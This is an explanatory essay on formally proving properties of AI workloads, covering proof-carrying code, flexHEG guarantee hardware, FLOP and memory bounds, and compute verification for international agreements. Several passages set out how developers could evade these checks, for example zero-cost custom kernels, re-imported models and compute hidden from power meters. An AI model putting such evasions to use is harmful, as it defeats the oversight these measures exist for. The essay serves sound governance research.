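# Which properties of AI training and inference can be formally proven

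## What it means to prove something about an AI workload

A formal proof about a computer program is a chain of logical steps, each simple enough for a machine to check, that ends in an exact statement about the program. Engineers have long used such proofs on chip designs and on small pieces of critical software. More recently, researchers have suggested using them to govern artificial intelligence, by having the chips in a data centre run a job only if it comes with evidence that it follows agreed rules. Whether this can work depends on the rules, because some statements about an AI job have short proofs that take little computation, while nobody knows how to find proofs of others.

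Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) that can run only "proof-carrying code". The term goes back to the computer scientist George Necula's work in the 1990s and means software that ships with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification, an exact statement in a formal language of what is to be proven. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for any arrangement in which secure hardware checks a proposed action against formal rules before the action can happen. They would require the same kind of check on DNA synthesis machines and drones. In Omohundro's later version, in *Regulating AGI*, a participant submits an action together with a proof, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof is valid.

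The plan relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of strings to search grows exponentially with the length of the proof, while the time needed to check a proof is proportional to its length. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, fits into about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore do the searching, as long as people control the specification and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that code that passes such checks will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify. They want AI tools to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code. They don't claim to know how to specify "don't harm humans" and would start with computer security. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, something can violate it. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably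 Safe AI*, sets a higher standard than persuading a judge and asks for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

An engineering design for the hardware followed in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the system, flexHEG for short, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the components in detail. A small, auditable "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks the rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering, either by making the tampering visible afterwards or by permanently disabling the chip. Only parties named in advance can authorise new rules. In the more robust layout, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody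 has to rely on the chip's own reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the intended uses as counting and capping FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of computation), limiting dataset size and verifying model architecture. It also describes the modules as conceptual, though Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that works from power measurements.

### Three kinds of claim

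A workload is a training or inference job, which consists of a program, its input data and the hardware it runs on. Training sets a model's numerical weights, and inference uses the finished model to produce outputs.

Rules for AI workloads involve three kinds of property. A resource property concerns what the workload consumes or contains, for example that a training run used no more than 10^26 FLOPs. A provenance property concerns where something came from, for example that a developer trained a model only on the files in an agreed list. A behavioural property concerns what a trained model outputs or can do, for example that it never gives working instructions for making a nerve agent.

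Policy proposals tend to mix these kinds of claims. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* aims to make it possible to verify that a model passed certain safety evaluations, that its developer trained it with data safeguards, and that nobody altered a workload. The last two claims are about provenance. The first is behavioural, but it covers only the inputs in the evaluation, and readers could easily mistake it for a promise about all inputs.

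### Four kinds of evidence

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a provable contract can accept cryptographic signatures, zero-knowledge proofs or proof-carrying code. People use the word "proof" for all of these and for audits, but they fail in different ways.

A machine-checked logical proof derives its conclusion from axioms, and a checker confirms every step. If the checker is correct, the proof has no chance of error, and its conclusion can cover executions that nobody will ever run. Applying that conclusion to a real system still requires trusting the checker, the specification and the proof's model of the hardware. Omohundro gives an example in which the hardware model is wrong. In a "row hammer" attack, certain patterns of memory access flip bits in DRAM chips and Nvidia GPUs. A proof that assumes memory holds whatever the program last wrote there is still mathematically valid, but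 it doesn't protect against this attack.

A cryptographic proof typically shows that a particular computation gives a particular result. It has a soundness error, the probability that the checker accepts a false claim. If one round of checking misses a false claim half the time, forty independent rounds all miss it about once in a trillion attempts, and practical systems aim lower still. Anyone relying on the proof must still trust the checker's code, the translation of the original program into the equations that the proof is about, and the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. The proof covers only that computation. It is just as valid if the program is harmful, and it gives no information about what the developer's other machines were doing.

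Most of these methods rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 256 bits. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. A developer who publishes the hash of a model's weights today cannot later present different weights without the mismatch showing. (If outsiders could guess the file, the developer mixes in random bits first; otherwise they could hash their guesses and compare.)

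If a developer commits to a dataset of a billion documents with one hash of the whole dataset, checking a single document means processing all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash is left. To show that a document belongs to the committed dataset, the developer provides the document and about 30 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which total less than a kilobyte. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the committed one.

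A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A developer could use one to show that the weights behind a published commitment give a certain output on a certain input, without revealing the weights. In many such systems, the prover rewrites the computation as equations and commits to all the intermediate values, using an encoding that spreads any single error across much of the encoded data. The checker then inspects a few randomly chosen positions, while added random numbers mask the real values. Omohundro values these systems as much for compression as for secrecy, since they shrink long proofs to very short certificates. He also warns that only some of the systems called zero-knowledge actually are.

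A hardware attestation is a statement about which code or data a chip loaded, signed by the chip with a secret key held in protected memory. A valid signature shows that the key signed the statement. Believing that the statement is true also requires trusting the manufacturer, the secrecy of the key and the physical protection around it. Petrie and Aarne report that significant flaws sometimes turn up in the trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) behind such statements, and that as of April 2025 Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They describe automated checking by flexHEG as "a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof". It would keep the developer's data private, but believing its result would require trusting a sealed box, so it is an attestation under the distinction drawn here.

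A statistical audit checks a random sample of the work. In one version, which Petrie and Aarne take from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, the hardware stores hashes of memory snapshots from random moments. The developer later produces the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The guarantee processor could also recompute a random portion of the work as it happens. To check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

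Such an audit is more likely to find a false step when more of the steps are false. If a fraction *f* of the steps is false and the auditor recomputes *k* steps chosen at random, the audit misses all the false steps with probability about (1 − *f*)^*k*. For *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, that is about 5%. If only one step in a million is false, the same audit misses it 99.97% of the time. The soundness error of a cryptographic proof, by contrast, has the same upper bound whether one step is false or a million are. Relying on an audit therefore means trusting that the developer could not predict the sample and that cheating too small to show up in it does little harm.

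Recomputing a step does not always reproduce the same bits, because floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits and the chip rounds after every addition. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding drops each 0.4, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101. AI chips split long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order on another chip model or another run, so two results computed honestly can differ in their last digits and have entirely different hashes.

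### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A common objection to proving properties of AI workloads is that two decidability theorems from computer science already rule it out. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

The halting problem is to write a program H that takes any program C and any input *i*, and outputs "yes" if C halts on *i* and "no" if C loops forever (University at Buffalo, *The Halting Problem*, 2010). No such H exists, because if it did, one could write a program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts.

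Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to everything that programs compute. Take any set S of functions such that some program computes a function in S and some other program computes a function outside S. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to S. (A function may be undefined on some inputs, namely those on which the program never halts.)

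The proof turns a decider for S into a solution of the halting problem. Assume the function that is undefined everywhere is outside S; if it is inside, use the complement of S instead. Pick a program *b* whose function is in S. Given any program *a* and input *i*, write a new program *t* that first runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then runs *b* on its own input. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* computes the same function as *b*, which is in S. If *a* never halts on *i*, then *t* never outputs anything, so its function is outside S. A decider for S, given the text of *t*, would therefore determine whether *a* halts on *i*, which no algorithm can do for every *a* and *i*.

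Proof-carrying code avoids part of the difficulty, because the gatekeeper only has to check a certificate that somebody else has found. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) identifies the part that remains. If a program breaks a rule against performing some forbidden operation, watching it for long enough will expose the violation, but no sound system of checkable certificates covers every program that obeys the rule. One example is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not a sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

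This loss is tolerable for a gatekeeper that admits only certified programs, because it will turn away some harmless jobs but will not admit a harmful one. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction arises in adversarially constructed programs rather than typical ones, so an ordinary program is less likely to run into it than the theorem might suggest.

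Both theorems concern a single algorithm that must handle arbitrary programs, and they do not rule out a proof about one given program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives from Rice's theorem that any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. This correctly rules out a test that works on every possible system, but it does not rule out a proof for a particular system designed with that proof in mind. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the undecidability in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* and conclude that engineers can still build an unlimited number of systems that come with proofs, by combining components with proven properties through operations that preserve those properties.

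Rice's theorem also applies only to properties of the function that a program computes. It doesn't cover whether the program's text contains a loop, or whether the program halts within a million steps, which one can check by running it for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every such rule decidable, but that any checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole limit on some program.

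A restricted language helps more. If developers can only write fixed lists of tensor operations (arithmetic on large arrays of numbers), with no loops whose length depends on the data, every program halts. Petrie and Aarne consider a framework of this kind for AI chips. It would suit much of present practice, since an ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of computation for each input. Some models fit less well because they route data to different sub-networks depending on its content. For these, the guarantee processor could log the operations the chip performs. It would then not need to predict branches, but the job could no longer be fully checked before it starts. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly until some condition holds, may never halt. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the loop after a set number of rounds.

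Real machines are finite, so exhaustive checking would in principle settle any question about them. Melo and colleagues describe checking a fixed network with an *L*-bit input by running it on all 2^*L* inputs and judging every output. The problem is therefore decidable, but this procedure takes too much computation to be practical. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, *L* is 6,272 and the number of possible images has 1,889 digits.

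One can put the same four questions to any claim about a workload:

1. Can anyone state the claim exactly? "At most 10^26 FLOPs" is nearly a specification once the parties agree on how to count; "harmless" is nowhere near one.
2. Is the claim decidable, and if so, for arbitrary programs or only for those in a restricted language or under a time limit?
3. What does the proof cost to produce and to check, compared with the cost of the workload itself?
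4. What must one still trust? Security engineers call this remainder the trusted computing base: everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that the proof does not itself cover.

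## Counting operations, memory and parameters before a program runs

A checker can often work out how many FLOPs a job will use before the job starts, because the number of FLOPs in most tensor operations depends only on the shapes of the arrays and not on the values in them. The checker needs a computation graph, which lists the tensor operations, their shapes and the data that passes between them. It adds up the FLOPs for each operation to get a static bound, an upper limit derived from the program's text without running it.

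### From one matrix product to a training run

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an *m*×*k* matrix by a *k*×*n* matrix produces *m* × *n* numbers. Each number is a sum of *k* products, which takes *k* multiplications and about *k* additions, so the whole product requires about 2*mkn* FLOPs. Suppose 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) pass through a weight matrix of 4,096 × 16,384. The matrix holds about 67 million parameters, and the multiplication takes 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 × 16,384, or about 2.75 × 10^11 FLOPs.

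The factor of 2 is a convention. Because the hardware executes a multiplication followed by an addition in one instruction, AIcrowd's *flop counting model* counts the pair as one operation, which halves the total. Under that convention, a cap of 10^26 FLOPs would allow twice as much arithmetic. Anyone who writes such a cap has to specify the convention and how to count functions such as exponentials and operations on low-precision numbers.

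Parameter counts come from the same shapes. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and an intermediate width of 53,248. Each layer contains seven large weight matrices:

| Matrix | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268 million |
| Key | 16,384 × 1,024 | 17 million |
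| Value | 16,384 × 1,024 | 17 million |
| Attention output | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268 million |
| Gate | 16,384 × 53,248 | 872 million |
| Up | 16,384 × 53,248 | 872 million |
| Down | 53,248 × 16,384 | 872 million |

That makes 3.19 billion parameters per layer and 401.6 billion across all layers. Two more matrices, which translate between the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the model's internal numbers, add 4.2 billion. The total is 405.8 billion, which matches the model's name. A rule that caps parameters should count every large array the job keeps from one step to the next, because a developer could otherwise feed in weights as "input data".

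Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs. In the forward pass, which computes the model's output, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2*N* FLOPs. The backward pass computes how the error would change with each weight. If a layer computes *Y* = *XW*, the backward pass multiplies the error signal for *Y* by the transpose of *W* to get the signal for the layer before, and multiplies the transpose of *X* by the error signal to get the correction to *W*. Each of these products takes as many operations as the forward product, so the backward pass adds about 4*N* FLOPs per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, uses this "standard approximation" to compare fifteen models.

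The training figures for Llama 3.1 405B provide a check on the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens, and *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025) puts the Llama 3 training corpus at over 15 trillion. Meta may have calculated its budget with the same rule, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be.

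The shortcut is also not an upper bound, because it leaves out the part of attention (the step in which each token draws information from other tokens) that involves no parameters. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, breaks down the computation in a Llama 3 layer by operation, and two of the layer's nine matrix products involve no parameters. For the 405B model, each of these two takes 2 × *T* × 16,384 FLOPs per token and layer, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context. With 8,192 tokens of context, they add about 8% to the forward pass. With 131,072 tokens, they take more FLOPs than all the products with weight matrices combined. The model ignores later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so software that skips those comparisons saves about half of this added computation. A bound should therefore be calculated from the graph, while 6*ND* is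 useful for spotting gross mistakes.

Producing the bound takes little computation. The forward pass has 1,134 matrix products, nine per layer, plus one for the output, and the backward pass brings the total to about 3,400. If every training step has the same shapes, a checker can bound a run of more than 10^25 FLOPs by doing a few thousand short multiplications and then multiplying the result by the number of steps.

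### Peak memory

Memory use depends on the order of the operations as well as their shapes. A tensor is alive from the operation that creates it until the last operation that uses it. The checker goes through the operations in order, adds up the sizes of all live tensors at each step, and records the largest total. In the example above, at two bytes per number, the input takes 17 MB, the weights 134 MB and the output 67 MB, so 218 MB are alive during the product. Inference can free the input straight afterwards, but training has to keep it because the backward pass uses *X* again. For the same reason, training has to hold intermediate results from every layer at once.

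Developers can reduce this memory use through recomputation, in which the program discards intermediate results and reruns parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing every layer once raises the operation count from 6 to about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would raise the training total from 3.8 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOPs. The checker must therefore analyze the graph as it stands after the developer has decided what to recompute.

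Operator fusion also changes operation counts and memory use. A compiler may merge several operations into one kernel, a small program that runs on the AI chip, so that intermediate values stay in fast storage next to the processing units instead of main memory. This lowers peak memory use but can increase the amount of arithmetic. In *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, thomasjoerg explains how XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, decides what to fuse, and notes that fusing other operations into a matrix product can force the chip to recompute them. A bound derived from the unfused graph therefore holds for the operations listed there, but applying it to the compiled kernels requires evidence about the compiler.

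A job also uses more memory than the total size of its live tensors. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) describes how PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, requests GPU memory in large segments, rounds tensor sizes up (often to a multiple of 512 bytes) and keeps freed blocks for later use. In one of the paper's examples, the same tensors need 196 MB or 118 MB depending only on when the program frees one of the blocks.

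Shi and colleagues' tool, xMem, runs the first three training steps on an ordinary processor, records every memory allocation, and replays the record in a simulation of the GPU's memory manager. Over about 5,200 runs, its median error was roughly 3% for convolutional networks (mostly image models) and 4% for transformers, the architecture behind language models. DNNMem, an older tool that works from the static graph, was often off by 10% to 30%. On three larger language models on an Nvidia A100, xMem's error was between 1.0% and 9.0% and DNNMem's was between 37% and 52.3%. The comparison may understate DNNMem's accuracy a little, because its code is not public and Shi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description.

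xMem's memory estimates can be too low. Shi and colleagues ran jobs with the estimate as a hard memory limit. In their main experiment, 7 of the 22 models had a failure rate above 20%, even though the median error stayed below 10% for every model. xMem so far covers only single-GPU training, while large training runs spread one model over thousands of chips.

To bound peak memory, the compiler could assign each tensor a fixed address before the job starts. The highest address in use is then the peak, and a checker only has to confirm that no two live tensors overlap. A memory cap is also easy to enforce without a proof, since the memory manager can refuse any request that would exceed it, although the job then crashes.

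### Loops, changing shapes and custom kernels

The count fails when the list of operations depends on information unavailable to the checker in advance, as in a loop that runs until some condition holds. Compilers try to work out how often such loops run, but according to Apple's *Number of iterations analysis*, a documentation page for the GCC compiler, the result is in many cases correct only under assumptions that the compiler may be unable to confirm. Machine-learning libraries separate loops whose length is known in advance from those whose length is not. In a copy of the source code of JAX (Google's library for numerical computing) hosted by Objax, the first kind becomes a "scan" with a fixed number of rounds, and the second becomes an open-ended "while" loop. PyTorch's *Optimize Memory Utilization with while_loop* shows the open-ended form, in which the developer supplies a condition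 and a loop body but no count.

Shapes can also vary, for example with the length of a user's prompt. *Computation Cost Inference*, from yobx, documents a tool that in this case returns a formula instead of a number, with names such as "batch" and "seq" standing for the unknown sizes. Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains that JAX instead records a function's operations once, using placeholders, and reuses the compiled program only for inputs with the same shapes and number formats. Each compiled program therefore has fixed shapes, so a prompt of a new length needs a new program and a new count.

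The third obstacle is custom kernels, which developers write for speed. The graph may show only such a kernel's name and its input and output shapes, and those shapes don't limit how much arithmetic the kernel performs.

The checker can still compute a worst-case count in many of these cases. If the program's text states a maximum number of rounds for a loop, the checker multiplies the count for the loop body by that number. If a shape varies up to a known maximum, the checker puts the maximum into the formula, which is safe as long as the count never falls as the size grows.

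If Llama 3.1 405B generates text until it produces a stop token, with a cap of 100,000 tokens, multiplying by the weight matrices takes at most 8.1 × 10^16 FLOPs. The attention products add about 4.1 × 10^16 if the program stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and starts from an almost empty prompt. The total bound is 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPs. If the model stops after 2,000 tokens, it uses about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, 75 times less than the bound. The bound is still valid, but a developer with a fixed budget would have to reserve far more compute than most jobs need.

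Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a guaranteed limit on how many are used makes the worst-case operation count much tighter. The experts a token will use aren't known before the run, but if the program always picks the same number of equally large experts, the choice doesn't affect the number of operations per token. For these models, *UberWeb* sets *N* in the 6*ND* rule to the number of active parameters per token. One such model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Without a guaranteed limit on active experts, a checker would have to count all of them for every token, giving 4.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 31 times as many. A memory bound has to include all 400 billion parameters in either case.

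For a custom kernel, the developer can reveal the code so that the checker can analyse it like any other program. If the developer refuses, a time limit still gives a crude upper bound on the number of operations. Petrie and Aarne put the maximum speed of an Nvidia H100 at about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so a kernel that the hardware stops after one millisecond can perform at most about 2 × 10^12. This bound depends on the clock and the stopping mechanism working correctly. It also assumes that the chip ran at full speed, so it overstates the count if the kernel spent most of its time waiting for memory.

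### Declaring the work to flexHEG

A FLOP cap is decidable for any program, as are rules with a time limit, but checking the cap by running the job can take as much compute as the job itself. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how relevant Rice's theorem and similar limits are to AI chips. The flexHEG design gives developers three ways to describe their work, none of which requires the guarantee processor to analyse an arbitrary program.

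With a static declaration, the developer submits the complete computation graph before the job starts. This graph is a list of operations with no branches to predict. The guarantee processor checks it against the rules and later confirms that the chip is performing those operations.

Mixture-of-experts models have no exact static graph, because their routing depends on the data. For a FLOP cap, however, the graph only needs an entry for "any two experts of this size", or however many the model uses, and the bound is as good as for an ordinary network. Checking a rule about which chip sends what to which other chip would still require the actual routing.

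With a dynamic declaration, the developer's software reports each operation as the chip performs it, and the guarantee processor logs the operations it has confirmed, so it never has to predict which branch a program will take. Checking during the job instead of beforehand does little harm for a FLOP cap, because the processor can halt the job at the limit. But if a rule can only be checked at the end, such as one about the finished model's structure, a violation may be found too late to keep the computation from being wasted.

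The logs also get large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes one kilobyte to describe. The combined log for one workload then grows by 1 GB per second with 100,000 chips and by 10 GB per second with a million, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single guarantee processor could hold a copy, so the processors would have to share the analysis or keep summaries. A running total of FLOPs is one of the few summaries that stay small.

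The third option is a restricted framework, in which developers can reach the chip only through a limited set of commands. The framework can exclude loops whose length depends on the data and require developers to state the model's dimensions up front, which makes a limit on layers or parameters trivial to check. Developers would have to change how they work, and the framework would have to be extended for every new technique that doesn't fit its commands. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting a tool such as PyTorch instead of starting from scratch, but point out that its code wasn't designed to be secure and could contain vulnerabilities.

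They would put most of the ambitious research effort into dynamic declarations, because these allow more kinds of workload than a restricted framework and reveal less to outsiders than a manual audit. They estimate that a language for describing workloads and a system for checking the descriptions would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate existing kernels into the language would take about 4 more. The language must be precise enough to check against the hardware and flexible enough for real work, but not so flexible that the result can't be analysed. For FLOP and parameter caps alone, a static declaration with worst-case entries seems a better starting point, because it needs no prediction and gives an answer before any computation happens.

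### What existing counters do

Software that counts FLOPs exists, though its developers built it for other purposes. PyTorch's *torch.utils* (2023) documents a counter that intercepts each operation, applies a formula to it and adds the result to a total. The formula for matrix products is 2*mkn*, and the built-in formulas for attention give an upper bound when the model ignores some tokens. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* describes the results as "shape-based and formula-defined". However, the counter works while the program runs, and its total includes only operations that the program performs while the counter is active.

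PyTorch's counter adds zero to the total for any operation without a formula, unless PyTorch can break the operation down into ones that have formulas. This matters little to someone comparing two of their own designs, but it would be a serious problem for a regulator, because a developer could move most of the arithmetic into a custom kernel that has no formula. One version of the documentation shows how to list the operations that the counter skipped. But a developer could keep a custom operation off that list by registering a formula for it that returns 0. PyTorch's own example formula returns 0, with a comment that this is meant for operations that require negligible computation.

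JAX comes closer to providing a static bound. It translates and compiles a function for given shapes, and the developer can request a FLOP count before running it. In an example from JAX, a function that doubles one number and adds another gets a count of 2.0, although both numbers are integers and the function does no floating-point arithmetic. JAX's developers call these figures estimates for visualization and debugging. They warn that the output format may differ between versions and even between calls, and that some systems may produce no output.

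XLA sums the costs of the operations in the graph and uses them to predict how long a kernel will take, so that it can choose which operations to fuse. thomasjoerg reports that predicted and measured times mostly agree, with outliers usually within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to choose between two ways of fusing operations, because only the order of the predictions matters.

The PyTorch and JAX documentation for these counters doesn't mention any machine-checked proof that the totals are correct. For the restricted language of a static declaration, the proof would have to show that the counter's total is never smaller than the number of FLOPs under the agreed definitions of the listed operations. It would need a lemma for each type of operation, an induction over the list, and a rule for loops with a maximum number of rounds. The counter would also have to reject any operation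 it doesn't support, whereas PyTorch's adds zero. This looks like a modest project by the standards of software verification, and a regulator would no longer have to trust the counter's own code.

A verified counter would still bound only the graph it receives. A developer could declare a small job of 10^22 FLOPs, run it exactly as declared, and use the same chip for something else overnight. The bound would be correct, but it would not cover the chip's other work or the rest of the data centre.

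## Counting the compute of a whole cluster

Enforcing a limit on the total compute used to make a model, such as the thresholds in some AI laws, requires counting the compute from every chip and every job that contributed to the model. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a developer could misreport this under ordinary bookkeeping. It could report that 80% of a data centre serves users and 20% trains models, when the whole facility is working on one training run. Or it could present one large run as several unrelated smaller ones, carried out one after another.

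### A tally that travels with the data

Their remedy is to attach the count to the data. The guarantee processor on each chip's data path, which they call an interlock in this role, keeps the count as follows:

1. The operator switches every chip off, long enough for its memory to lose all stored data, and then on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new session identifier for its chip and sets that chip's FLOP counter to zero. The counter rises as the chip works.
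3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session identifier the interlock knows about, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any identifiers that are new to it. For the ones it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of a chip's log is then the total computation that could have influenced the data on that chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then has separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. If each chip instead kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own FLOPs twice.

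This tally provably never comes out too low if the local counters don't undercount, nobody can alter a log in transit and no data bypasses the interlocks. The proof is by induction over the messages. At the start, every memory is empty and every count is zero. When a chip computes, its own counter rises by at least the amount of work done. When a message arrives, the sender's log covers all the work behind the message, and the receiver's log covers all the work behind the data it already holds. Counters only rise, so the higher of the two counts for each source covers both. Researchers in distributed computing use the same construction, called a vector clock, to determine which events could have affected which others.

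The three conditions are not theorems. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring the local count by reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code it runs or estimating the count from its power use, and they assume that one of these methods is accurate enough. Protecting the logs takes cryptography, and making sure no cable bypasses an interlock takes physical security.

During a long output, a chip could keep computing after its interlock has sent the log but before all the data has left. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and stops the output if the chip exceeds the allowance. Any resulting overcount doesn't build up, because receivers take the higher count instead of adding the counts together.

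However, the tally can be far too high. If one job sends a small file to an unrelated job, the receiving job's log adds all the compute counted for the sender. The tally also misses work that never leads to a message. If a chip generates a hundred practice problems for another model and discards them all, no other chip's log will include the compute it used.

The log stays small because each new operation changes a number instead of adding a line. Each chip needs 16 bytes for its identifier and 12 for its count, so the log takes about 3 MB for 100,000 chips and about 30 MB for a million, which is little next to the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. The full computation graph, growing at 1 GB per second, would reach nearly 8 million GB over a 90-day run.

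### Data from outside the cluster

The induction starts from empty memories, so the proof does not cover anything that enters later without a log. For example, a developer could save a model after 10^26 FLOPs of training, carry it out of the cluster, and bring it back as "training data" with a compute count of zero.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock hash all outside data and log the hash and the amount of data. The data then needs either an audit or a delay. For an audit, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking where the samples came from, and attests that people produced it. This is statistical evidence and depends on the auditor's judgement. A delay only requires evidence that the hash existed some time ago, which an auditor or a public blockchain can supply. Small amounts could enter without either, as long as the log records the running total.

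In Petrie and Aarne's example, flexHEG halts every workload at 10^26 FLOPs, and outside data has to be at least three months old. A developer who wants to reach 10^27 must save the model, wait three months and start again. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and at least 30 months, though ten runs have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months. The rule therefore slows the violation down a great deal but doesn't prevent it. They think a delay of a few seconds could be enough against parallel runs that secretly belong together, and the interlock could impose it by holding the data in a buffer.

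### Why a total is harder to prove than a part

The tally covers only chips that have an interlock. A developer can prove something about one run by handing over a file, such as a graph, a log or a signed certificate. To prove its total compute, the developer must also show that nothing else ran. No file can establish that, because an honest developer and one hiding a second cluster in another building could hand over the same files. Evidence that nothing else ran has to come from meters, inspections and records of where chips went.

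The total matters especially for international agreements. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of a party's training and inference compute among the claims that others may want to verify. Researchers have proposed two main ways to handle the negative claim. One is to account for all large-scale compute. The other is to leave undeclared work uncounted but make it hard to get the results out.

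### Accounting for all large-scale compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into four claims about compute use on a large scale, by which they mean thousands of AI chips for several months:

- The declared work took place as declared.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden clusters.

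If all four are true, it follows logically that no large-scale violation took place. The one flaw in the deduction is that two violations, each slightly below the threshold, could add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each part to allow for this. They track chips instead of electricity, data or algorithms because electricity has many other uses and the other two take up so little physical space.

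To check the third claim, a verifier reruns random parts of the declared work on hardware it trusts, estimates how much compute all the declared work should have needed, and compares that estimate with readings from sensors in the data centre. Undeclared work would make the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow, raise the power draw or change its pattern over time. Baker and colleagues expect considerable imprecision even in the best case, so the method suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared compute. Keeping the error small might take one sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

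The fourth claim depends on physical security. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to confirm that nobody is collecting them in a secret data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues base their analysis on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet.

In later experiments, reported in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimated how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. The energy a chip spends on one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same meter reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

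They derive an upper bound on hidden work from two limits. Hidden work can only use energy that an honest run of the declared work might also have used, and it has to fit into the machine time the declared work leaves free. The bound is a theorem about their model of power use, and its inputs are measurements on Nvidia A100 chips.

If the verifier has only the meter and a check on the declared number format, the bound on hidden work is 1.16 times the machine's full capacity over the period. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The 1.16 figure is a worst case and may not be achievable, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Rerunning the declared work lowers the bound to 0.34 if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, but there is no deployable way to determine that yet. If the clock speed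 is unknown, the bound stays near 1. With further restrictions on what the hidden work may be and on the chip's idle power, the bound falls to 0.059.

Even that last figure may leave room for a serious violation. If it held for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the output of 5,900 of them, which is still "large-scale" in Baker and colleagues' sense. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that it holds at that scale, and they give no bound for a whole facility. They also assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. They measured energy with the chip's built-in counter rather than an external meter.

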